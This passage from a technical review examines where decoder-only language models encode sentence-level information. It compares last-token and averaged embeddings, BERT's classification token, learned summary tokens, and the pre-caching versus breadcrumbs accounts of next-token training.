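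To measure it, they took ten models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters and calculated how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a small change at each input position. In the main comparison, they averaged the results over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The profiles were often U-shaped, with tokens near the start and end having more influence than those in between. They scored each theory by the average distance its predicted influence would have to move to match the measurements, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with values of $\lambda$ estimated from each model's layers.

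These profiles are averages over many texts, and the content of a particular sentence can override them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the bias for a network before training and expects a trained network to try to bypass it with content-dependent attention. Attention weights can also overstate how much a token contributes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* reviews evidence that models often attend heavily to the first token whatever it means, while keeping its value vector small so that it contributes little. All of these profiles concern the next-token prediction, but a hidden state could contain sentiment that has no effect on the next word.

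In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that averaging the hidden states avoids the bottleneck. Let $A_{ji}$ now stand for the total influence of input $i$ on position $j$ across all layers. They bound the sensitivity to input $i$ by $K A_{ni}$ for the last token and by $\frac{K}{n}\sum_j A_{ji}$ for the average, where $K$ is a constant. They infer that the average is more robust because it combines a token's influence on every position.

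Averaging increases the share of early tokens, which can influence nearly every position, and reduces the share of late ones. The final token influences only its own position, so averaging divides its influence by $n$. In the four-token example with $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, averaging raises the first token's share from 26% to 50% and cuts the last token's from 39% to 10%. A plain average is therefore close to the worst choice for a review whose overall meaning depends on its last clause.

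### Giving early positions access to later words

Researchers can also find out how much the causal mask limits a model by working around it. Much of this work concerns text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that similar texts have similar vectors. Tang and Yang compared several methods without changing the models' weights. They used 42 datasets in seven categories from MTEB, a benchmark of embedding tasks. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100.

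| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 27.21 | 32.45 | 30.73 |
| Average of all tokens | 33.31 | 37.75 | 35.07 |
| Echo embeddings | 43.75 | 50.08 | 50.34 |
| One-word prompt (PromptEOL) | 44.78 | 45.37 | 47.02 |
| Token Prepending | 43.20 | 44.68 | 46.19 |
| KV-Embedding without re-routing | 40.96 | 45.02 | 45.13 |
| KV-Embedding | 49.37 | 53.41 | 52.70 |
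| Last token, mask removed | 22.28 | 25.52 | not tested |

Echo embeddings repeat the text in the model's input and average the hidden states of the second copy. The causal mask stays in place, but "bank" in the second copy can attend to "river" in the first. This beat averaging over a single copy by 10 to 15 points. When Ding and colleagues blocked attention from the second copy to the first, the average score on four sentence-similarity tasks fell from 68.00 to 54.25, while blocking a different region of the attention map left it at 67.89. The extra length alone therefore doesn't account for such gains.

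The benefit of repetition depends on the task. In Ding and colleagues' retrieval tests with Mistral-7B, which measure how highly the embeddings rank relevant documents, repetition raised the average over seven datasets only from 20.35 to 21.11, and scores fell on two of them. Still, the similarity results are good evidence that the vectors in a single copy lack information that later words would supply, though these results don't show what those vectors contain. The second copy's hidden states come from a different input, so finding a global feature in them wouldn't show that the model records it at the same words when it reads the sentence once.

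Token Prepending puts a placeholder token at the front of the text. Between layers, it copies the last token's hidden state into the placeholder, and every position can attend to it in the next layer. The fair comparison is with PromptEOL, the prompt that asks for the sentence's meaning in one word, since Token Prepending normally uses the same prompt and also reads the last token. Tang and Yang found Token Prepending slightly worse than the prompt alone on all three models. Using Mistral-7B, Ding and colleagues found small gains in classification (68.12 to 69.52) and sentence similarity (67.89 to 68.46), and small losses in clustering (23.10 to 22.11) and retrieval (8.15 to 7.84). These results are what one would expect if the mask had never limited the last token much, so they count in favour of the objection.

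Hierarchical Token Prepending, Ding and colleagues' own method, gives each sentence of a document its own placeholder. It copies the hidden state at the end of each sentence into that placeholder, then copies all these summaries to the front of the text. A word in the first sentence can therefore attend to a summary of the fifth. The embedding is an average over positions, where the mask should matter more. With this method, Mistral-7B's average retrieval score rose from 20.35 to 24.82. The method also reads an earlier layer than usual, but that explains little of the gain. On five of the seven datasets, reading an earlier layer raised the score for plain averaging only from 21.52 to 21.65. On sentence similarity, the method scored only 53.64, against 67.89 for the one-word prompt.

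Loosening the mask may not account for all of the retrieval gain. Ding and colleagues also applied the method to NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model whose bidirectional attention already lets early tokens attend to later ones. Its score on a dataset of scientific claims rose from 80.92 to 82.52. The added tokens must therefore help that model in some other way, perhaps by giving it more room to store information.

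KV-Embedding uses **KV re-routing**. In selected layers, Tang and Yang copy the last token's key and value to the front as one extra entry that every position can attend to. They also use a one-word prompt and average the last token's vector with the mean of all token vectors. The two KV-Embedding rows in the table differ only in the re-routing, which adds about 8 points on each model.

The extra entry contains only information that the last position already had. Because the entry is useful, the last position in the original model must already gather a usable summary of the text in those layers, which supports the objection. Its usefulness also implies that the earlier positions would produce better embeddings if they had this summary. That fits the prefix rule, but it gives no reason to think that earlier positions hold parts of the summary that the last one lacks.

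Removing the mask is the most direct way to let positions use later words, but doing so on a frozen model lowered scores by 5 points on Qwen3-4B and 7 on Mistral-7B. Tang and Yang attribute the drop to the models having been trained without attention to later positions. The drop is weak evidence of how useful later words would be to a model that had learned to use them.

Li and colleagues removed the mask from Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it with labels, so that it could adapt. The effect depended on whether the labels were for words or for sentences:

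| Task | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities, CoNLL2003 (F1) | 74.76 | 93.19 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes (F1) | 77.41 | 92.10 |
| Two-way sentiment, SST2 (accuracy) | 96.67 | 97.36 |
| News topic, AGNews (accuracy) | 95.38 | 95.68 |
| Financial sentiment, Twitter (accuracy) | 91.87 | 91.54 |
| Five-way sentiment, SST5 (accuracy) | 62.31 | 60.50 |

Named-entity recognition labels each token from its own vector. Whether "Washington" at the start of a sentence is a person or a city may depend on the next word, which the mask hides, so masking hurts performance on this task. On sentence labels, the versions with and without the mask scored within two points of each other. Each used the pooling that worked best for it, which was the last token with the mask and max pooling without it. The mask was hardly a disadvantage once the last position had been trained to collect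 what the label required, but an off-the-shelf model has not had this training.

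## The missing classification token

The causal mask lets the last position attend to the whole text, so a decoder could reserve a position there for a summary. According to the second premise, decoder-only models have no such reserved position. BERT has one, the classification token, which is a good example of what decoders lack.

### What BERT's token learns to do

*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) calls this token [CLS]. Its starting vector is the same for every text, so anything its hidden state later contains about a film review must have come through attention.

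BERT's pre-training has two tasks. In masked language modelling, the model predicts each missing word from the vector at that word's position, so it makes no predictions from the classification token's vector. In next sentence prediction, the model receives two passages. Half the time the second passage followed the first in the source text, and otherwise it is a random passage from the corpus. A classifier has to tell the two cases apart using only the final vector at the classification token. The finished model was right 97% to 98% of the time, so that vector must carry information about both passages.

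This is still a narrow purpose for describing a text. Devlin and colleagues warn that the token's final vector $C$ is "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". Fine-tuning adds a matrix $W$ with one row per label, computes the label probabilities as $\text{softmax}(CW^T)$, and adjusts all the model's weights using labelled examples.

The token's attention also suggests a narrow role. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia of up to 128 tokens each. In most layers, the classification token spread its attention about as widely as other tokens did, but in the last layer the entropy of its attention was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attending equally to about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues attribute this to next sentence prediction, which uses the vector from this layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers*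 (2019) estimated how much each input token contributes to the classification token, and its results suggest that the second sentence of a pair contributes more than the first.

Putting the classification token at the front may also be a disadvantage. Ke, He and Liu (2020) point out in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* that some attention heads focus on nearby tokens. They argue that if the model treats the classification token's position like a word's, those heads will favour the first few words over the rest of the sentence.

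### The last token as a substitute

A decoder can't use a classification token at the front of the text as BERT does, because under a causal mask that token would attend only to itself and its hidden state would be the same for every text. Classifiers built on GPT-2 therefore use the final-layer hidden state of the last token. Leemann and colleagues point out that even BERT doesn't strictly need its classification token to function.

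The last token in a decoder can attend to all the text before it, but decoder pre-training includes nothing like next sentence prediction. The fact that the film review was favourable may help the model a little in predicting what follows the full stop, but the fact that a sentence has just ended probably helps more.

The last token also varies between texts. If the reviewer leaves out the full stop, the classifier has to use the vector at "happy", which also represents that word. The classifier might then learn to recognise cheerful final words instead of favourable reviews.

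### The token and the training signal

The second premise, the missing token, is easy to confuse with the third, the missing reward for a summary. The brief argument by Kirsanov and colleagues mentions the token but not the reward. Yet a model can have either one without the other:

| | No direct reward for a summary | Direct reward for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| **No special token** | GPT-2 as released | Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on sentence labels |
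| **Special token** | BERT pre-trained without next sentence prediction | BERT with next sentence prediction |

Devlin and colleagues tested the bottom-left case. They pre-trained a version of BERT only to predict masked words, then fine-tuned it in the usual way. Its accuracy on two-way sentiment was 92.6%, compared with 92.7% for standard BERT. On a task that pairs questions with passages, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Next sentence prediction evidently helped with relations between two texts but did almost nothing for sentiment, where the fine-tuning labels were enough of a signal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to predict sentence labels from an ordinary last token, and it did well, so the special token isn't necessary either.

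A stronger test keeps the classification token but changes the training signal. In *Condenser*, Gao and Callan (2021) observe that BERT's classification token is "dormant" in many middle layers. They add a temporary two-layer head that predicts the missing words from the word vectors at layer 6 and only the classification token's vector at layer 12, the last layer. The head can use what layers 7 to 12 compute only through that one vector, so training rewards the model for collecting useful information there. Gao and Callan then discard the head, which leaves a model with BERT's original architecture.

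BERT and Condenser were both fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. With 500 training pairs, the correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) was 68.6 for BERT and 76.6 for Condenser. With all of the roughly 6,000 pairs, it was 82.5 and 85.6. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences come from the same section of a Wikipedia article, the models were almost level, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.73 after 1,000 examples and 0.80 each with the full data. That task closely resembles next sentence prediction, which was part of BERT's pre-training, so BERT's classification token already had relevant training.

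The comparison is imperfect because Condenser started from BERT's weights and trained for eight more passes over the same text. Still, extra training alone doesn't obviously explain why the advantage was large on one task and nearly absent on the other. The content of the classification token seems to depend mostly on the training objective. This makes the third premise, that training includes no target for a summary, more important than the second. If a developer added a special token to the end of every text but didn't change the loss, there would be little reason to expect a summary there.

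### What BERT stores at its other tokens

A model with a classification token can also represent sentence-level features at other token positions. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained probes on a frozen BERT for five sentence-level properties, with 100,000 training sentences per task. They compared probes on the average of all tokens except the classification token with probes on the classification token alone. The table gives accuracies for two of the 12 layers, with the classification-token figures calculated from the differences they report.

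| Property | Layer 6: average | Layer 6: classification token | Layer 12: average | Layer 12: classification token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Object singular or plural? | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Two clauses in the wrong order? | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

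Across all 12 layers, the average matched or beat the classification token in 54 of 60 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions were on clause order in layers 8 to 12, where the classification token led by one to four points. This may be an effect of training on next sentence prediction, since judging whether one passage follows another is similar to judging whether two clauses are in a natural order.

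To find out which tokens the averaged probes relied on, Mohebbi and colleagues gave each token a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}} \cdot h_i$$

Here $y$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, $h_{\text{avg}}$ is the averaged vector and $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$. The score is high when $h_i$ points in the direction that increases $y$.

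The important tokens differed from task to task. For sentence length, the important tokens in the upper layers were the full stop and BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a text. For tense, they were word endings such as "-ed" and "-s", and for whether the object was singular or plural, they were "a", "an" and the plural "-s". When two neighbouring words were swapped, their scores rose sharply.

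Clause order is the most relevant case for global features, because no single word determines it. Swapping the clauses in "The glass broke and I cut myself" makes the sentence odd but leaves it grammatical. The highest-scoring tokens included "and" and "but". Mohebbi and colleagues then compared each token's vector in the original and reversed versions, which requires no probe. The vectors changed considerably at the conjunction and hardly at all at other words. BERT therefore encodes a relation between two clauses largely at the conjunction.

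These scores depend on the probe, so the researchers retrained the probes on a tenth of the data. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.84 on average, depending on the task. The researchers also saw very similar patterns in RoBERTa, an encoder trained without next sentence prediction.

The result for "and" couldn't occur in a decoder, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the second clause. The general finding that a model can record a sentence-level property at a particular ordinary token, even when a special token is available, applies better to decoders.

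### Decoders with learned summary positions

Some researchers have trained decoders in ways that encourage them to collect information at chosen positions. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a modified GPT-2 with 152 million parameters. The researchers inserted meta-tokens, which have no meaning of their own, at random places in the training text, about one for every ten tokens of context length. The training loss excludes predictions of these tokens. In an additional attention step, each meta-token attends only to itself and earlier meta-tokens, so meta-tokens can pass information through a separate channel.

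Shah and colleagues pre-trained the model on 98 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on four artificial tasks, such as recalling an item from one of several lists. It did much better than an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data. A version with a longer context window recalled list items with 93% to 100% accuracy in texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its accuracy never exceeded about a third when it had to count how often an item appeared in a marked stretch of text.

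They also tested how much information the meta-tokens hold. They froze the model, passed the final hidden state of the last meta-token through a noisy bottleneck, and measured how well a small decoder could predict the answer from what remained. For the same amount of information passed, the errors were lower than with the last ordinary token. This is direct evidence against the last ordinary token as a summary, but it is weak because they trained and scored the bottleneck on the same 50 examples. In the list task, a meta-token also comes right after the list that contains the answer, so it may help as much by marking the list's position as by storing its contents.

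Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, go further and build one vector per sentence. Their model, Thought Gestalt, processes one sentence at a time. Tokens attend directly to earlier tokens in the same sentence, but can access earlier sentences only through a memory of up to 40 of these vectors. To make each vector, the model takes the hidden state at an end-of-sentence marker after layer 7 of 12 and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Tokens in the sentence after the film review can therefore attend to the review's single vector, but not to "superb" or "dull".

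The only training objective is next-token prediction. Gradients from errors in later sentences pass back through the memory to the computation that produced the earlier vectors, so the model learns to store information that helps predict later sentences. With about 85 million parameters and 50 million training tokens, the model reached a perplexity of 23.2, against 24.0 for a matched GPT-2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. GPT-2 was still more confident when repeating a name word for word from an earlier sentence, which suggests that the sentence vectors lose some exact wording.

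Three control experiments help to separate the token from the signal:

- **Markers alone.** Adding sentence-boundary markers to an ordinary GPT-2 improved its perplexity only from 24.0 to 23.7.
- **No corrections from later sentences.** Thought Gestalt kept its markers and memory, but later errors no longer shaped the stored vectors. With 30 million training tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0. The scaling trend that Borazjanizadeh and McClelland report implies about 31 for an ordinary GPT-2 with that much data.
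- **A mask alone.** In a GPT-2 whose tokens could attend only to their own sentence and to the end markers of earlier ones, perplexity was 31.9 with 50 million tokens.

The second control is the best evidence that the training signal matters more than the token, since a reserved position without the signal did worse than no reserved position. The third control shows that a signal isn't always enough. Later errors could still influence that model's end markers, but its lower layers had to use markers that did not yet contain much information about their sentences. Thought Gestalt avoids this by making the layer-7 vector of a finished sentence available even to the early layers processing the next one.

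Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, add no special token. They use the punctuation marks and line breaks that are already in the text, and change the mask so that distant words are out of reach. In the notation used earlier for the causal mask, their rule is

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i \text{ and } (j \le a \ \text{ or } \ i - j \le n \ \text{ or } \ t_j \text{ is a separator}), \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

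Each token can attend to the first $a$ tokens of the text, the $n$ tokens just before it, and every earlier separator. Suppose $a = 1$ and $n = 2$ in the film review. "Happy" can then attend to "The", both commas, "I", "left" and itself, but not to "superb" or "dull". The commas come right after those two words, so they are the obvious place to store what the words contributed. Information can also pass forward through neighbouring tokens from layer to layer, so the mask encourages storage at separators but does not force it.

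Chen and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch with this mask. Their tests included LAMBADA, which requires predicting a word from the broader context of a passage, and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Attention | LAMBADA accuracy | SciQ accuracy | Share of cache kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.28% | 81.50% | 100% |
| 64 neighbours, no distant separators | 26.74% | 75.80% | 15% |
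| 64 neighbours and separators | 28.97% | 80.10% | 25% |
| 128 neighbours and separators | 33.18% | 82.60% | 32% |

With 128 neighbours, the restricted model matched full attention on both tests. Another experiment controls for the possibility that separators help partly because keeping them means keeping more of the cache. Chen and colleagues applied the mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retraining, using 256 neighbours. The model solved 77.2% of school mathematics problems while keeping 47% of the cache, compared with 77.8% with full attention. A version that used the same amount of cache for a longer run of neighbours instead of separators solved 70.9%. Keeping tokens at regular intervals also did worse than keeping separators.

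This last experiment is relevant to ordinary decoders because Llama-3 had no training that favoured separators. Chen and colleagues ran it because Llama-3 gives a large share of its attention to punctuation, but attention alone would be poor evidence that punctuation tokens store a summary. Clark and colleagues found that BERT gives over half its attention in layers 6 to 10 to the separator token. That token attends almost entirely to itself and the other separator, and changing the attention it receives barely affects the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to it when their function does not apply to the input. In Llama-3, by contrast, removing distant punctuation clearly hurt performance. When the separators were kept, the model could usually retrieve a sentence planted in a long text even after the sentence's words had left the cache.

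So Llama-3's punctuation evidently holds some information about the preceding text, as commas do for sentiment in Tigges and colleagues' experiments. None of these tests measures how much of a global feature the punctuation holds, or whether other positions hold it too. A decoder can learn to concentrate information when its training leaves few other ways to pass it on. In ordinary training, every later token can attend to "superb" and "dull", so it isn't clear that an ordinary decoder also concentrates information.

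## Why next-token training leaves information at earlier positions

Training scores the hidden state at the first comma of the film review on how well it predicts the next word, "the". At the full stop, the target is the first word of the next sentence. Neither prediction seems to need a record of what the reviewer thought. Probes do find sentence-level features in decoders, although the third premise, that training has no target for a summary, would alone give little reason to expect sentiment to be registered at either position. Next-token training must therefore produce these features in some less obvious way.

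### Three signals in one gradient

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. Rofin and colleagues split this gradient according to how each part relates to a single hidden state. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and let $L$ be the sum over all positions. Now pick the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $k$. The symbol $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ stands for the same loss with a "stop-gradient" on that hidden state. The loss has the same value, but the gradient calculation treats the hidden state as a constant and ignores any effect that passes through it. The three components are

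$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}} \right)$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

For the hidden state at "superb", they work as follows:

- **Direct learning** comes from the prediction made at "superb" itself, where the correct next token is a comma.
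- **Pre-caching** comes from predictions at later positions that attend to "superb". If the model predicts "happy" badly at "left", the correction can change what it computes at "superb".
- **Circuit sharing** comes from everything that bypasses this hidden state. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a change that improves a computation elsewhere also alters the computation at "superb".

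Rofin and colleagues prove that the three components add up to the whole gradient:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The stop-gradient terms subtracted in the first two components make up the third, so they cancel and the three components add up to the sum of all the $\nabla L_j$. Direct learning doesn't train the model to compute a feature at a position where it doesn't help predict the next token. If such a feature appears there anyway, pre-caching or circuit sharing is the likely cause.

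### Removing the signals

Rofin and colleagues tested this on the Majority task, using sequences of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten copies of the most frequent one. The feature "most frequent token so far" becomes useful for prediction only at the tenth token.

Rofin and colleagues kept direct learning in every version of the model. To remove pre-caching, they used myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). It blocks the gradient from each prediction to the hidden states at other positions. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but their errors no longer affect what the model learns to compute there. To remove circuit sharing, they gave the two halves of the sequence separate weights. With both changes, nothing in the second half can affect the weights that process the first half.

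First-layer probes recovered the feature least reliably when both signals were missing, and restoring either signal improved recovery. In the ordinary model, most of the influence during the random half came from circuit sharing. The model needs to find the most frequent token in the second half, and the weights that do this also run in the first half.

In a second task, Conditioned Majority, the model must identify the token that most often followed the letter A. The natural solution is for the first layer to mark each token that comes right after an A and for the second layer to count the marked tokens. The table gives accuracy on the first output token.

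| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| No circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Models solved Majority almost perfectly even when earlier positions recorded the answer only weakly. The position that needs the answer can attend to all ten random tokens and count them itself, so the early record was mostly a by-product. In Conditioned Majority, the later position needs an intermediate result that an earlier position must have computed, and without pre-caching the models didn't learn to compute it. Sentiment may involve both kinds of work, since adding up "superb" and "happy" resembles simple counting, but a negated phrase may need processing before a later position can use it.

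### Othello boards and children's stories

The board game Othello is a less artificial test, because a player's legal moves usually depend on only some of the squares. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 5.12 million random games, written as lists of moves. They called an occupied square useful if switching its owner would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise.

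They then measured how much each signal contributed to the model's record of a square. This required training the model twice, with the same starting weights and data order. The first run supplied the finished weights $\theta^*$ and a probe direction $w$. During the second, they calculated how much each component of each update reduced the mismatch

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( w \cdot h_{\theta} - w \cdot h_{\theta^*} \right)^2$$

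between the probe's reading of the current model and its reading of the finished one. Adding up these reductions gives the component's total influence. Positive values mean that it helped to build the feature. The table shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
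| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory predicts, and circuit sharing contributes the most. The model still records these squares, but probes read them less well than useful squares in every layer, and the gap widens with depth. The measurements cover one training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

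For language, they trained four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, more than doubling perplexity. It affected some features more than others. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well with and without pre-caching, and direct influence exceeded pre-cached influence for these features in all four layers.

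The exception was a feature for how far through the original story a token came. The model saw only an excerpt, so it had to infer this from the content. For this feature, pre-cached influence was larger than direct influence in the second and third layers. Of the language features studied, it is the closest to a global one, since it hardly changes within an excerpt and depends on more than the current word. However, it is only one feature in a very small model.

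### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for why earlier hidden states help with later predictions. Under their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also help predict later tokens, so the model computes them without any training signal from later positions. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs but can't learn to pre-cache, so the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary models, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching matters.

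They first confirmed that transformers pre-cache when a task requires it. At each position, the model received a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$ it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it only had to repeat $x_n$. Computing the sine of each number as it arrives is useless at that position but makes the later sum easy. Ordinary models reached a normalised loss between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Ordinary models computed the sines even when $p$ was 1%, where each sine had about a 90% chance of not being needed for any later answer.

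Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences:

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic, with earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |

Earlier positions lower the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs provide about 94% of the benefit. The last row tests whether preparing for later predictions makes the ordinary model's current prediction worse. A model that only had to predict the next token, and was given ready-made hidden states for the past, had a loss only 0.02 lower, so the effect is small.

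Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of open research models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap between the myopic and ordinary versions grew with model size. These models started from ordinary pre-trained weights, so the gap partly reflects how well each could adapt after losing a signal it had already been trained with. Still, the trend suggests that results from GPT-2 understate pre-caching in larger models.

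The gap of 0.76 that Rofin and colleagues found is therefore surprising, because their model was much smaller than GPT-2. The two studies used different data and amounts of training, but their versions of myopic training also block the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues block it before the model computes keys and values, so the matrices that produce these can still learn from later predictions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it afterwards, which also prevents those matrices from learning how to make earlier tokens useful to later ones, so some of their larger gap may come from poorly trained attention.

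Models can also pre-cache at meaningless tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, with extra zeros as padding. Lengthening the padding from five digits to ten raised the ordinary model's accuracy on problems with two five-digit numbers to 99%, but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model could apparently do useful computation at the padding positions, although predicting the next zero there requires no arithmetic.

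A 2026 result supports breadcrumbs on a narrower question. Researchers can sometimes predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state, an ability called look-ahead, and pre-caching was an obvious candidate explanation. Rofin and colleagues tested it on features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature at the token where it was most active and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones:

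$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the model's predicted distribution for token $j$, measured by KL divergence, and $i$ is the position of the removed feature. A high $Q$ means that the feature mainly affects later predictions. Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The directions these maps used matched high-$Q$ features less closely than low-$Q$ ones. Predicting these later tokens therefore seems to depend more on features that help predict the next token.

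The pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses differ less than they seem to about where a global feature is stored. Under both, earlier positions hold information that later ones can use. Under pre-caching, a feature can appear at a position where it doesn't help predict the next token. Breadcrumbs should appear only where the feature does help, but Wu and colleagues' myopic models still use the same weights at every position, so circuit sharing can spread a feature beyond those positions even without pre-caching.

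### Why the last vector need not hold everything

A training target for a complete summary would look quite different from next-token prediction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define such a summary as a "belief state". It is a vector $b_n$ that predicts the rest of a text as well as the full text so far does:

$$P(t_{n+1}, t_{n+2}, \dots \mid b_n) = P(t_{n+1}, t_{n+2}, \dots \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

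A recurrent network has to carry an approximate summary of the past in its state, but a transformer can look up earlier tokens when it needs them. Teoh and colleagues argue that these lookups remove any pressure to compress the past into each hidden state.

To create that pressure, the paper adds a second objective, in which a small network must predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. It proves that a model which meets both objectives perfectly has a belief state at every position, because the current hidden state gives the distribution of the next token, that token and the current hidden state give the next hidden state, and so on to the end of the text. In the paper's experiments, adding this objective made representations more compact than next-token training alone. This supports the third premise, since next-token training alone evidently doesn't compress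 the past as far as the model could.

Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so information can stay spread out, but a model may still draw mostly on its latest hidden states. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) examined this in an eight-layer transformer trained on web text. They compressed blocks of 16 consecutive positions into discrete codes and measured how much information each code shared with the final-layer state that determines the next token. The latest block shared the most, although blocks much further back remained informative. They then measured how much the other 15 positions in the latest block added once the code for the last position was known. The normalised score was about 0.3, much lower than for the whole block, so the last position accounted for most of the block's link with the prediction.

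How long earlier computation stays relevant depends on the task. In artificial sentences with mostly local grammar, the information shared between the prefix and the model's decisions fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, the prefix shared a comparatively large amount of information with decisions several steps later. These results count against the idea that a decoder usually leaves evidence scattered and collects it only at the last moment, but they don't show where sentiment is stored, because the scores come from coarse codes and concern the next token.

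### What the last vector must contain

The strongest theoretical support for reading the last token comes from the prediction task itself. A model computes its next-token prediction from the final-layer vector at the last position, so that vector must contain whatever the prediction requires. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, formalise this as predictive sufficiency. A summary $s$ of the text is sufficient if

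$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_{n+1} \mid s(t_1, \dots, t_n))$$

If a model predicts perfectly, its last vector must be a summary of this kind. For example, when numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, the mean and variance of the numbers so far are enough to predict the next one. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and recovered these statistics from the last vector with linear probes. The vector at the tenth number encoded that number exactly but gave only noisy estimates of the previous nine.

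Another experiment in the paper shows how quickly such a summary can change. Each symbol in a sequence depended on one of four unobserved classes, and the class could change at every step. A probe on the vector at position $n$ recovered the best forecast of the next class with 90.8% accuracy. The vector at position $n+1$ could have preserved this forecast, since the symbols it was based on were still available. But the model now had to forecast the following step, and accuracy on the earlier forecast fell to 66.6%, with large differences between training runs.

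The argument stops at information that changes the next prediction. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives the exact cost of omitting something from a vector $z$:

$$\text{cost} = E\left[\, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi \,\|\, \bar\pi(z) \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the best possible next-token distribution given the whole text, and $\bar\pi(z)$ is its average over all texts that produce the same $z$. If omitting a property leaves the distribution unchanged, the model can drop that property without increasing its loss. Hong adds that being sufficient for several future tokens is a stronger condition than being sufficient for one.

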